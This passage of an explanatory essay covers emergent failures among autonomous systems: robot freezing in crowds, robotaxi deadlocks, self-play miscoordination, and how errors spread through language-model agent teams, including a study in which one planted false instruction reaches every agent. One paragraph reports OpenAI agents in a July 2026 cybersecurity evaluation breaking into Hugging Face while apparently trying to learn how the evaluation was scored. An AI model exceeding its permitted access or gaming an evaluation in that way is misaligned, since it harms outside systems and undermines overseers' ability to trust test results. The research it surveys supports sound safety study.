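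*Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal, 2026) compared planners in a simulated 3-by-3-metre square with 11 to 21 pedestrians. One planner, ORCA, received everyone's exact position and velocity and used a fixed rule that any two parties share the work of avoiding each other. It reached its goal without a collision in 95% of runs with 11 pedestrians but only 75% with 21, and it froze more often as the crowd grew. Freezing can therefore occur even when a planner has perfect information about where people are and a built-in assumption that they will cooperate.

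The paper's own learned policy did better. It trained with at most 16 pedestrians, yet it succeeded in 86% of runs with 21 and stood still less than 1% of the time. This depended on capping the number of neighbours the policy receives as input. Without the cap, a larger crowd filled inputs that had always been empty in training, and success with 21 pedestrians fell to 2%. A policy that avoids freezing can therefore still fail badly under distribution shift.

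Another approach is to follow people who are already going the right way. *HiCrowd* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a trained policy to pick a suitable group and a conventional controller to steer the robot after it. In simulations that replayed people's recorded walks, the robot stood still 0.1% of the time, compared with 5.6% when the same controller headed straight for the goal. The robot also crossed a busy museum hall 20 times, and the researchers noticed no freezing or collisions. For safety, it moved only while a person held its handle, so visitors may have been making way for that person.

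*Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations* (2026) describes successful demonstrations of a learned planner in a gym, a subway station and a shopping mall, including one trip of 109 metres. Demonstrations like these show that robots can get through real crowds, but not how often they get stuck.

Many simulations can't test cooperation. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) uses one in which 20 simulated people avoid one another but do not react to the robot. This keeps a policy from scoring well by forcing people aside, but it also means that no one makes room for the robot.

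### Two cautious planners face to face

In all these tests, the robot was among real or simulated people. A second cautious robot is harder to deal with than a person because its hesitation gives little indication of what it will do.

In the opening example, two driverless cars, A and B, are in a narrow street. When A slows down, B's model has two explanations: A may be giving way, or it may be checking before it goes. B's forecast becomes less certain, so B slows down too. A's model now has the same two explanations for B's behaviour, and both cars stop.

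Whether they get going again depends on what each model infers from the other's waiting. Say that A will set off once the probability that B intends to go is below 5%, and that it starts at even odds. Each second that B stands still multiplies the odds that B intends to go by

*r* = P(B stands still | B intends to go) / P(B stands still | B is giving way).

If B has an assertive human driver, *r* might be 0.5, because a driver who wanted to go would probably have moved by now. After five seconds the odds that B intends to go are 1 to 32, a probability of 3%, and A sets off. But if B is a cautious car that intends to go and is waiting until it is sure what A will do, it will stand still for almost as long as a car that is giving way. With *r* = 0.98, the probability that B intends to go is still 47% after five seconds, and it takes 146 seconds to fall below 5%.

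B's software makes the same calculation about A. The more cautious both cars are, the closer *r* gets to 1 and the less either can learn from the other's waiting. At *r* = 1 the odds never change, so the cars deadlock permanently, each waiting for the other to move first.

### Advance and retreat without progress

The cars can also fail to pass each other while moving. Suppose both models learned from human drivers, both use *r* = 0.5, and the cars stop at the same moment. Five seconds later, both set off. Each detects the other coming, brakes, backs up and starts counting again. Computer scientists call this a livelock, in which systems keep changing what they do but make no progress.

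A livelock occurs only if A and B start moving at nearly the same time. If A starts well before B, B has time to detect the movement and stay where it is. Two copies of the same software, with the same thresholds and delays, are more likely to start together than two human drivers, who rarely start at exactly the same moment.

Joint prediction does not rule out either failure. Trautman notes that two agents meeting head-on can pass on either side, and he compares this to people who step the same way and then both switch. The joint forecast contains two equally good solutions, and two separate robots may choose different ones.

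Rules that guarantee safety may not guarantee progress. In one of Zhu and colleagues' simulations, the robot and all the people around it used ORCA. There were no collisions, but in 23% of runs the robot failed to reach its goal within three times the normal duration. The failure rate was only 3% in a second simulated crowd, so the result depends on the setting. ORCA is not a learned model. The researchers also had to adapt its commands to a robot that cannot move sideways, which may have slowed the robot.

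The cafeteria robot once got into a harmless livelock with a person. When a collision was imminent, the robot stopped driving forward and turned on the spot to look for a clear path. One visitor noticed this and kept moving with the robot to stay in front. Trautman and colleagues called this the "robot dance", but they still preferred a robot that keeps moving, because people cannot tell whether a motionless one is waiting for them or switched off.

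Measures of freezing can miss this kind of failure. Zhu and colleagues, for instance, count the moments when a robot's speed is zero, so a robot that kept moving back and forth without making progress could score almost perfectly.

### Why learned policies misjudge strangers

Developers often train a policy by self-play, in which it practises with copies of itself. The copies can develop habits that work well among themselves but confuse anyone else. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without talking. If they choose the same lever, they earn a reward of 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

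Players who train together settle on one of the nine better levers and earn 1 every time. But two players from separate training runs, who have each settled on one of the nine at random, have only a one in nine chance of matching and earn 0.11 on average. If both chose the tenth lever, the only one that stands out, they would earn 0.9 every time.

Hu and colleagues found the same weakness in agents playing Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. One type of agent averaged about 24 with the partner it had trained with, but only 2.5 with partners from separate runs of the same training method. Their remedy, other-play, randomly relabels equivalent choices, such as card colours, during training so that agents can't rely on arbitrary habits. Other-play and an extra training task together raised the score with unfamiliar partners to about 22. The extra task alone raised it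 to almost 18.

People do not play like copies of an agent. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen and earn points for each soup. Across five kitchens, agents trained with copies of themselves did well with those copies but much worse with people. Agents that had practised with a model of human play generally worked better with people.

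Later work reduced the problem by varying the training partners. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) trained Overcooked agents with many different partners, including unskilled ones from early in training. When paired with people, these agents outscored both self-play agents and agents trained with a model of human play. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) trained a driving policy over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres with copies of itself that drove in different styles. The policy beat the previous best results on three benchmarks without training on their traffic. Self-play can therefore produce policies that cope with unfamiliar drivers if the copies are varied enough, though these benchmarks did not include another company's robotaxis.

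Robots that move through crowds have a related weakness when people don't cooperate as expected. Zhu and colleagues tested the same planners among simulated people who reacted to the robot and others who followed recorded human paths and ignored it.

| Planner | Success, people react | Success, people ignore it | Collisions, people ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiCrowd | 100% | 88% | 12% |
| CrowdAttn (learned) | 100% | 55% | 44% |
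| ORCA (fixed rule) | 77% | 61% | 26% |
| SARL (learned) | 78% | 24% | 71% |

None of the planners had a collision when people reacted to the robot. Real pedestrians fall somewhere between reacting and ignoring the robot, since few would walk straight into one they had seen. The results still suggest that a planner can look safe because everyone else is avoiding its robot.

Robotaxis from different companies might misjudge each other in a similar way. Cars in one fleet might creep forward when they are about to go, while cars in another might do so only to see past a parked van. Each fleet would then misinterpret the other's cars, even though it interprets its own correctly.

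### The Austin standoff

The robotaxi standoff in Austin in October 2026 looks like a case of cautious systems blocking one another, but the evidence is thin. It consists of a video, a description by the person who filmed it, a blog post by Herger and an article that a user uploaded to 凤凰网. Neither the post nor the article quotes Waymo, Zoox or Tesla.

According to 凤凰网, the Waymo and the Zoox met head-on, and the Tesla Cybercab also became involved. The Cybercab repeatedly reversed and returned, which resembles a livelock more than a deadlock, in which it would have stood still. The article does not describe how the Zoox moved. It also says that no car would give way, which does not fit its account of the Cybercab backing up to make room.

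The article attributes the standoff to separate algorithms that cannot negotiate across brands, whereas human drivers would settle the matter with eye contact or a gesture. This explanation is plausible, but it is the article's interpretation. The cars also had little exposure to one another. Zoox began deploying its vehicles in Austin in March 2026, and the Cybercab opened to the public there on 4 September, less than eight weeks before the video appeared.

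The standoff meets only some of the conditions for an emergent failure caused by an uncertain output:

| Condition | Austin standoff |
|---|---|
| An uncertain output triggered the failure, and the correct output would not have | Unknown |
| One car's action affected another's behaviour | Very likely, since the cars moved back and forth in front of one another |
| Cutting that path would have removed the harm | Likely, if each car could have driven down the street alone |

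The first condition depends mostly on the cars' forecasts. The Waymo may have computed a high probability that the Cybercab would give way, and the Cybercab may have returned because it interpreted the Waymo's slow approach as hesitation. But a fixed rule about reversing, another vehicle behind the Cybercab, or a car waiting for remote assistance would also be consistent with these movements. In any of those three cases, perfect forecasts might not have prevented the standoff.

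The November standoff has a clearer starting point. Alvarez reported that the Waymo turned into the wrong lane. A machine-learning model could have misidentified the lane, or the map could have been wrong. The Cybercab was stuck between that car and another Waymo. If it had no room to move, the failure was closer to an ordinary obstruction than to two planners misjudging each other.

凤凰网 expects such standoffs to become more frequent as the three fleets grow. If cars meet at random, the number of meetings between two brands rises with the product of their fleet sizes, so doubling both fleets would quadruple the meetings. More meetings would also give the companies more data about one another's cars. Investigators could test whether uncertain forecasts caused the October standoff by replaying it with each car's recorded forecasts corrected and checking whether the cars still blocked one another.

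## How do errors spread among language-model agents?

Language-model agents communicate by passing text to one another. In a typical team, an orchestrator splits a job into parts, several subagents work on them, and the orchestrator assembles the answer. Each agent's output becomes part of the next agent's context, which is all the text a model receives before it writes. The next agent therefore receives only the text of that output, not the computation that produced it.

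Suppose an orchestrator asks a subagent what year a bridge opened. The subagent's model assigns probabilities of 0.5 to 1931, 0.3 to 1932 and 0.2 to 1928. The subagent writes "The bridge opened in 1931", the same sentence it would write if it were certain. A detector that reports a label without its score loses information in the same way.

*From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of uncertainty in language models, warns that an agent may treat another's uncertain message as fact, starting a cascade of errors. It also reports that teams often fail because agents don't ask for clarification about ambiguous messages. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) proposes attaching a record of the sender's internal state to each message, to pass on the sender's uncertainty along with its decision. The receiving agent would need a way to read that record, which ordinary text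 messages do not provide.

### How uncertainty vanishes at the hand-off

One way to measure a model's uncertainty is to ask it the same question many times and see how much the answers differ in meaning. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers with meaning *i*, the semantic entropy is

−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ.

The entropy is 0 if all the answers agree, and 1.03 for the subagent's three possible years. The orchestrator has read only that the bridge opened in 1931, so it will probably repeat that year every time, which gives an entropy of 0. The entropy is 0 because the message clearly gives one year, even though the year the bridge opened is still uncertain.

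*Lost in Communication* (Emde, Goel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether measured uncertainty is preserved in this step by having an orchestrator relay a subagent's answer to a question. The study applied four standard uncertainty estimators to both agents, using three models with published weights, on tasks that involved recalling facts, estimating magnitudes and using tools. The orchestrator's uncertainty correlated only weakly with the subagent's, even when the relayed content was fixed.

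Emde and colleagues call this loss vanishing uncertainty. An operator who monitors only the agent that writes the final answer will therefore learn little about risks that began elsewhere. The experiment covers a single hand-off and measures the loss of a warning signal, not how many wrong answers follow.

Sending a confidence score with a message helps only if the receiver knows which claims the score covers. If the subagent writes "opened in 1931, built by a Danish firm, confidence 0.5", the 0.5 may apply only to the year, but the next agent could take it to cover the builder too. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) calls this structural flattening, where the message keeps the value but loses its link to a particular claim.

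Probabilities from several agents may also be inconsistent with one another. Suppose three agents each assess a different bidder for a contract that only one can win, and they report probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Each estimate is reasonable alone, but they add up to 1.5, and the total cannot exceed 1. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* reports totals more than twice the permitted maximum. It tested three remedies: giving the agents retrieved documents, telling them about the full set of options, and asking another model to reconcile the numbers. Each remedy failed or made the problem worse in some cases.

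Uncertainty estimates can still help an orchestrator. Knowlton, Guha and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems*, used semantic entropy and a related measure to guide how a team of agents worked together. This gave more reliable results than coordination without them on tests of reasoning, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. How well it worked depended on model size and the chosen threshold.

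### How often an error survives the next agent

*PropUQ-MAS* (2026) separates an agent's own mistakes from those it inherits. An agent's output is wrong if the agent makes a mistake itself or takes over an error from at least one agent whose message it reads. In a chain, let ℓ be the probability that an agent makes its own mistake and *a* the probability that it adopts an error it receives. If these events are independent, the probability *e*ₙ that agent number *n* is wrong is

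*e*ₙ = 1 − (1 − ℓ)(1 − *a* *e*ₙ₋₁).

With ℓ = 0.05 and *a* = 0.8, the first agent is wrong 5% of the time and the fifth 16%. In a very long chain, the error rate approaches 21%. If the agents adopt only one error in five, the rate levels off at about 6%. Agents in both chains are equally reliable on their own, so the difference is due entirely to how often they adopt errors from the agents before them.

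An agent that reads more messages is exposed to more errors. If it reads messages from three other agents, each wrong 5% of the time, it is wrong 16% of the time at *a* = 0.8. This calculation ignores the possibility that disagreement among the three messages might prompt the agent to check. It also assumes that errors are independent, but a checker built on the same model may share the original mistake.

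### A model built from each agent's response

An agent can also pass on part of an error, tone it down or add to it. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how much an error changes each agent's text. The same team of agents answers the same question twice, once as usual and once with an error inserted. A separate language model then compares the two runs and scores the differences from 0 to 1 on four channels: factual errors, hallucinations (invented content), unfaithfulness to sources and irrelevance to the task.

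Let *x*ᵥ be the list of differences in the input of agent *v*, and *y*ᵥ the list for its output. The model has two steps:

*x*ᵥ = *A*ᵥ *f*ᵥ and *y*ᵥ = *M*ᵥ *x*ᵥ.

Here *f*ᵥ lists everything that could have changed the agent's input: the inserted error, if the agent sees it, and the changed outputs of the agents it reads. The matrix *A*ᵥ describes how these combine into the input. The local response matrix *M*ᵥ describes what the agent does with the changed input.

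With two channels, factual errors and hallucinations, *M*ᵥ might have the rows (0.6, 0) and (0.3, 0.5). If the input differs by 0.5 in factual errors and not at all in hallucinations, the output differs by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 in factual errors and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 in hallucinations. Given a false date, for example, this agent passes on part of the error and invents some related detail.

Yu and colleagues estimate both matrices from paired runs, allowing no negative entries. They then connect the agents. If *v* reads *u*'s output, the effect of *u* on *v* is *M*ᵥ times the part of *A*ᵥ that handles *u*'s message. The matrix *W* lists these effects for all pairs. Let *z* be the difference at the point where the error enters, *B* the matrix that describes how it reaches each agent, and *M* the matrix that holds all the local responses. The output differences *y* of all the agents then satisfy

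*y* = *MBz* + *Wy*.

Substituting the equation into itself gives a finite sum,

*y* = (*I* + *W* + *W*² + … + *W*ᴸ)*MBz*,

where *I* leaves its input unchanged and *L* is the number of links in the longest path through the team. The term with *W*ᵏ covers everything that arrives over exactly *k* links. The sum ends because no agent can read a message that does not exist yet. When a team works in rounds, every call to an agent counts as a new agent, so the calculation needs no condition on the spectral radius.

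In an example chain, a researcher writes notes, an analyst draws conclusions from them and a writer produces the answer. To keep the numbers simple, the example uses only the factual channel and assumes that an inserted error changes the researcher's input by 0.5.

The researcher passes on 0.8 of any change in its input. The analyst takes in all of the researcher's change and multiplies it by 1.25. The writer takes in 0.8 of the analyst's change and passes on half of that. So *W* has two nonzero entries, 1.25 from researcher to analyst and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from analyst to writer. *W*² has one nonzero entry, 1.25 × 0.4 = 0.5 from researcher to writer, and *W*³ is zero.

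| Term | Researcher | Analyst | Writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MBz* | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| *WMBz* | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| *W*²*MBz* | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Sum | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The analyst has a gain above 1, so it increases the error, but the writer removes more error than the analyst added. An engineer who looked only at the final answer would miss the analyst's weakness.

Now suppose the error is in the task description that all three agents read, and that the analyst and the writer each take in 0.4 of it directly. The writer's reading adds 0.1 to the change in the final answer and the analyst's adds another 0.1, so the total change doubles from 0.2 to 0.4.

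These matrices describe only an average response, as a fixed gain does for a car. A real agent may accept a slightly wrong date but reject an absurd one.

### How well the model predicts

Yu and colleagues tested three Qwen models with about 14, 9 and 122 billion parameters. Their main questions came from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. They ran each model in six workflows: a chain, parallel agents that vote, a debate, a hierarchy, repeated feedback, and a mesh in which agents exchange messages freely. To insert a factual error, they had another model change only a name, relation, date or quantity in the text.

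When all the agents received the error through the shared input, accuracy averaged over the six workflows fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. The largest model was the most accurate without errors, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 points when all the agents received an error. The loss also varied by workflow. With the 14-billion-parameter model, shared errors cut the mesh's accuracy from 38% to 8% and the feedback team's from 34% to 28%.

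The larger losses are weak evidence of how errors spread, because every agent could read the false statement for itself. They are more like the simultaneous errors of vehicles in a fleet that meet the same dark traffic lights. The small loss of 2 to 4 points is a better measure of how one agent's error affects the others. The teams tested already got most questions wrong, so the loss might be larger in teams that start with higher accuracy.

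The researchers used their model to predict the change in the final output and compared its predictions with those of three simpler methods that skip the steps in between. A rank correlation of 1 would mean a method put all the test conditions in the right order. The average error, like the differences, is measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Rank correlation (14B, 9B, 122B) | Average error (14B, 9B, 122B) |
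|---|---|---|
| One factor for everything | 0.25, 0.04, 0.27 | 0.29, 0.27, 0.27 |
| One factor per channel | 0.44, 0.09, 0.28 | 0.28, 0.26, 0.26 |
| One matrix from start to finish | 0.58, 0.46, 0.36 | 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Agent by agent | 0.84, 0.85, 0.83 | 0.24, 0.23, 0.22 |

The agent-by-agent model was much better at ranking the conditions but only slightly better at predicting the size of the effect. Its average error was larger than the effect on the writer in the three-agent chain above. A developer could use such a model to decide which team design to fix first, but not to show that a team stays within a set limit.

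Results also varied by subject. Across ten sets of questions, the rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 and the average error from 0.02 to 0.49. For questions about photosynthesis, the model ranked conditions well, with a correlation of 0.82, but its average error was 0.39.

The scores may also be unreliable. The language model that scored the differences for these predictions had information about the inserted error, which may have influenced its scores even though it was instructed not to treat that information as evidence. Yu and colleagues later compared their scoring model with GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 and found good agreement on factual errors (0.87) but less on hallucinations (0.60). They acknowledge that this check does not validate the earlier scores because it used a different scoring method.

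### Finding the agent to repair

The same approach can help find a faulty agent. An agent late in the chain may perform badly only because it received bad input, so Yu and colleagues subtract the part of its decline that the agents before it explain:

*r*ᵥ = max(0, Δ*h*ᵥ − Σ *w*ᵥᵤ Δ*h*ᵤ).

Here Δ*h*ᵥ is the drop in how well agent *v* does its job, and *w*ᵥᵤ is the share of agent *u*'s drop that normally passes to *v*. Suppose the researcher's score drops by 1.0 and the writer's by 0.9, and 0.8 of the researcher's drop normally passes to the writer. That leaves 0.1 of the writer's drop unexplained and all 1.0 of the researcher's, so the researcher needs the repair.

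In a test where the first agent had stopped doing its job, this method found the right agent 77% of the time. Looking only for changes in each agent's own behaviour found it 43% of the time. In another test, the researchers disabled one or two agents and let each method restore one agent's instructions. Accuracy rose from about 17% to 31%, close to the healthy team's 32%. However, the method needs a healthy run on the same question to compare with each faulty run, and an operator often wouldn't have one.

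Yu and colleagues also used their model to choose one agent to receive retrieved documents. This raised accuracy by 19 points on average over a team without documents and used 16% more tokens, the word fragments that language models process and companies charge for. Giving the documents to every agent used far more tokens, and accuracy was about the same with two of the language models and clearly higher with the third.

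### Errors that take over a team

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, found that a single error can spread to every agent in a team. They tested six widely used frameworks for building agent teams. In each, they added a plausible but outdated notice about a move to a new data source to the first agent's standing instructions, then counted how many agents repeated it or relied on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent had done so by the end. Some of these teams included an agent whose job was to review the work.

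How far an error spread depended on where it began. In two frameworks where a central agent coordinates the others, an error that began with the central agent reached the whole team. One that began with an outer agent reached only 15.9% of the team in one framework and 9.7% in the other. Yu and colleagues also note that an agent may adopt, revise or reject false information, and that the workflow then determines which agents receive the result. They credit this point to Huang and colleagues (2025), who studied teams with faulty agents, and to Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*.

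Xie and colleagues describe the spread much as epidemiologists describe an infection. If *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* has adopted the error by round *t*, then

*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ)*s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*))[1 − Π(1 − β*s*ⱼ(*t*))].

The product Π runs over all the agents *j* that agent *i* reads. β is the probability of catching the error from one of them, and δ is the probability of dropping it again in a given round. While few agents have the error, it grows if

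βρ(*A*) > δ,

where ρ(*A*) is the spectral radius of the matrix that lists who reads whom. For four agents that all read one another, ρ(*A*) is 3. The values that Xie and colleagues fitted to decentralised teams are β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. The left side is then 1.11, more than 40 times the right. At this δ, an agent that has adopted the error drops it in only one round in 40.

As with a line of cars, the condition misses errors that travel down a one-way chain. The researchers treat it as a rough guide rather than a calibrated prediction of risk.

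The study also measured how many rounds of work contained the error by the time someone corrected it. There was one such round when the correction came at step 2 of a workflow, compared with 3.9 at step 6. This number must rise with delay because it counts the rounds before the correction. It measures how much work someone would have to redo, but not whether the agents resist correction.

When Xie and colleagues inserted a plainly worded error into an ordinary message instead of the standing instructions, it reached the final product in few or no runs in almost every setting. The exception was one framework on tasks with strict rules, where it did so in 46.7% of runs. Agents may give more weight to standing instructions than to a message from another agent. The two experiments also counted different things, since an agent can repeat a false statement that the team later leaves out of its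 answer.

To stop errors from spreading, the researchers put a filter between the agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed claims. If a claim contradicts the record, the filter sends the message back for correction. One version uses less computation and passes uncertain claims on with a tag that marks them as unverified, while a strict version checks each of them first. The table compares both versions with asking every agent to review its own output. It covers only plainly worded errors, and shows the share of runs that gave a usable product free of the error and the tokens used per such run.

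| Framework | Self-review | Tag uncertain claims | Check uncertain claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 80.0%, 9,700 tokens | 91.7%, 17,100 tokens | 95.0%, 52,900 tokens |
| AutoGen | 96.7%, 18,000 tokens | 99.2%, 29,200 tokens | 97.5%, 75,800 tokens |
| LangGraph | 73.3%, 9,800 tokens | 94.2%, 13,600 tokens | 92.5%, 37,100 tokens |

Tagging did about as well as checking everything and used less than half the tokens. This suggests that keeping a claim marked as uncertain can be worthwhile even when nobody resolves the uncertainty. However, the filter also blocks contradictions, and the figures do not separate the two effects.

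Agents that debate each other can also settle on faulty reasoning. *The Value of Variance* measures uncertainty within each agent, between agents and in the team's output, and finds that the combined measure reliably indicates this failure.

### Errors that shrink along a chain

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend in *Hallucination Cascade*. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten subjects, from DNA to the Roman Empire, and let errors arise on their own. Each agent received the question and all the earlier answers. In the three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, a ratio, or gain, of about 0.64 over the whole chain.

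The researchers also followed individual claims from one agent to the next. The next agent corrected 35% of them, weakened 19%, left 21% unchanged and made 7% worse. Most of the rest disappeared, including some true ones. Factual accuracy fell slightly along the three-agent chain, from 0.789 to 0.769.

Part of the improvement probably comes from the change of model. In the main experiment, the averages by model match the averages by position in the chain because GPT-5.3 always wrote first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama-3-70B third. Llama might have had a lower score even without the earlier answers.

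Jamshidi and colleagues also tried all six orders of the three models. The final score was 0.263 or 0.271 with Llama last, and 0.326 or 0.338 with GPT-5.3 last. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.418 when it wrote first, so its score was about 0.09 lower, and therefore better, after it had read two other answers. This difference is a little over half of the 0.15 improvement in the main experiment.

The hallucination score can also count true details as hallucinations, because it gives the worst mark to any claim without a close match in a list of reference facts. GPT-5.3 had the worst hallucination score of the three models but the highest factual accuracy, which would make sense if it wrote more specific answers. A falling score may then partly mean that the text became vaguer. A single agent with access to retrieved documents was more accurate than the three-agent chain.

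### Independent and central coordination

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and programming, using the same tools, instructions and computing budget. In an independent team, agents work alone and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In a central team, an orchestrator checks the agents' outputs. In a decentralised team, the agents debate, and a hybrid team does some of both.

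The best-known result is that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams only 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from records of the agents' runs, how much extra computational work coordination failures cause, not how many more wrong answers the teams give. Kim and colleagues report that teams fail only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

| Structure | Amplification of work | Tasks solved | Numerical errors | Coordination failures |
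|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 20.9–24.1% | – |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 23.2% | 0% |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 18.3% | 3.2% |
| Central | 4.4 | 46.3% | 18.3% | 1.8% |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 26.4% | 12.4% |

The amplification figure of 17.2 is hard to interpret as spread between agents, because agents in an independent team exchange no messages and had no coordination failures. These teams have no one to catch a mistake. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, the figure on its own no longer helped to predict performance.

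The benefit of checking is clearer for particular types of error. Central teams left out needed information in 8.3% of cases, compared with 24.1% for independent teams. More communication can also do harm. Hybrid teams exchanged information in the most ways, but they had the most coordination failures, such as misread messages, and the most numerical errors.

Whether a team helps depends on the task. Centrally coordinated teams did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents can study news, filings and operations separately. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

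Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) put less weight on error growth in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the published version of the study. Their most reliable predictor is how well a single agent does. Once it solves about 45% of the tasks, more agents are unlikely to help. They present this as a practical rule, not a universal law. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) explains such limits theoretically, arguing that shared failures and limited communication leave some risk that adding agents cannot remove.

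### Why some studies find growth and others correction

The studies used different kinds of errors. Xie and colleagues planted a false notice about a data source, which no model could identify as outdated from general knowledge. Jamshidi and colleagues asked about subjects such as photosynthesis, where the next agent can often answer correctly on its own. In Yu and colleagues' tests of a single misled agent, the other agents still had the correct text. Errors seem to spread most easily when the receiving agent cannot check them independently, which corresponds to a high *a* in the chain formula.

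The studies are also limited as evidence about current teams because they used older models. Yu and colleagues used mid-sized open models. The newest models in Kim and colleagues' tests were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all leading models in 2025. Jamshidi and colleagues combined GPT-5.3 with two older open models. Today's leading models are considerably stronger and may catch more false statements about the world. Greater ability would help less with a notice like the one in Xie and colleagues' study, because an agent would need access to a reliable record to find out that the notice is outdated.

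### Which of these cases are emergent failures?

The experiments by Yu and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues show how an error passes from one agent to the next, but the researchers planted the error, so the failure did not start with an uncertain output. When Yu and colleagues gave every agent the same error, much of the harm did not depend on interaction between the agents.

Jamshidi and colleagues studied errors that the models made themselves. The 7% of claims that became more misleading from one agent to the next come closest to an emergent failure, because the change happened only when another agent rewrote them. The coordination failures that Kim and colleagues reported also need more than one agent, but their figures do not show how many began with an uncertain output.

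In July 2026, many OpenAI agents acted together during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. This makes it more likely that they shared a goal than that a mistaken output spread among them.

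## Can such failures be found before deployment, and do the rules require it?

A robotaxi can pass every test on an empty street and still get stuck when it meets another robotaxi. Developers can find such failures before release by running several systems together or by predicting the group's behavior from a description of each system. Regulators could require such checks, but most current rules apply to one vehicle or one company at a time.

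### Why testing each system alone is not enough

The case against relying on separate tests has four premises:

1. In a test of a single system, the tester decides how everything around it behaves.
2. In use, other autonomous systems react to it, and it reacts to them.
3. Some harmful situations therefore arise only when several systems run together.
4. Nobody can test every combination of systems that might meet.

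The first three premises are enough to show that a group can fail even though each member passed its own tests. For example, each of the seven sedans in the cruise-control experiment could follow a steady leader, but together they amplified a slowdown when they drove in a line. The fourth premise supports the stronger conclusion that testing groups before deployment cannot prove them safe either.

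Kabir and Papadopoulos defend this stronger conclusion in *Computational Intelligence for Safety Assurance of Cooperative Systems of Systems*. A carmaker can derive the safety requirements for a brake from those for the whole car. Engineers can't do the same for a network of connected cars and smart roads, because different organisations build its members, no organisation has authority over the others, and nobody writes a specification for the whole. Kabir and Papadopoulos add that the network has infinitely many possible configurations, so any safety model built in advance will be incomplete.

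Even when the number of configurations is finite, it soon grows too large to test. Suppose three companies each run four software versions in the same city, which makes 12 kinds of car. They can form 78 pairs, 364 groups of three and 4,368 groups of five, before a tester varies the street, the weather or the cars' positions.

Kabir and Papadopoulos propose monitoring safety during operation, and they illustrate this with a much smaller system. Three factory robots drill a hole, insert a screw and tighten it, and they can swap tasks if a tool breaks. Each robot is in one of eight states, depending on which tools still work, and there are six ways to assign the three tasks. That makes 8³ × 6 = 3,072 cases. A computer could check them all in advance, so the example doesn't show that this is impossible.

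### How contracts can make safety add up

One reply to the argument is that engineers don't have to test every combination if they know the limits of each system's behavior. An assume-guarantee contract lists assumptions about a component's input and states what will be true of its output if they hold.

For example, two driverless cars might be travelling one behind the other, both at 20 m/s. The leader's contract guarantees that the leader never brakes harder than 6 m/s². The follower's contract guarantees that the follower will not hit the leader, assuming that the leader keeps to this limit and that the follower's distance measurement is wrong by at most 2 metres.

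The follower can meet this guarantee by keeping far enough back. If the leader brakes at its limit, it stops in

20² / (2 × 6) = 33.3 metres.

Suppose the follower reacts after half a second and then brakes at 5 m/s². It needs

20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 50 metres.

The true gap must therefore be at least 16.7 metres, and the measured gap at least 18.7 metres to allow for the measurement error.

If both cars keep to their contracts, they will not collide, because the leader guarantees what the follower assumes about it. Neither company has to see the other's software or test the two cars together. Checking guarantees against assumptions would also expose the problem in Rushby's example, where a third component disturbs two that work well as a pair. Engineers could add the third only if its behaviour stayed within what the other two assume.

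Contracts of this kind also weaken the argument from infinite configurations. The follower's contract covers every leader that keeps to the braking limit, including cars that nobody has built yet. Kabir and Papadopoulos object to a different use of contracts, in which engineers prepare one for each foreseeable scenario and the system selects among them during operation. That approach requires engineers to foresee every scenario. A general limit requires less foresight, but it works only if neighbouring systems keep to it.

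Human drivers have not signed such a contract, and a rival company may refuse to. Without one, the follower has to assume that the leader may brake as hard as is physically plausible. If that is 9 m/s², the leader can stop in 22.2 metres, and the measured gap for each car has to grow by about 11 metres, from 18.7 to 29.8 metres.

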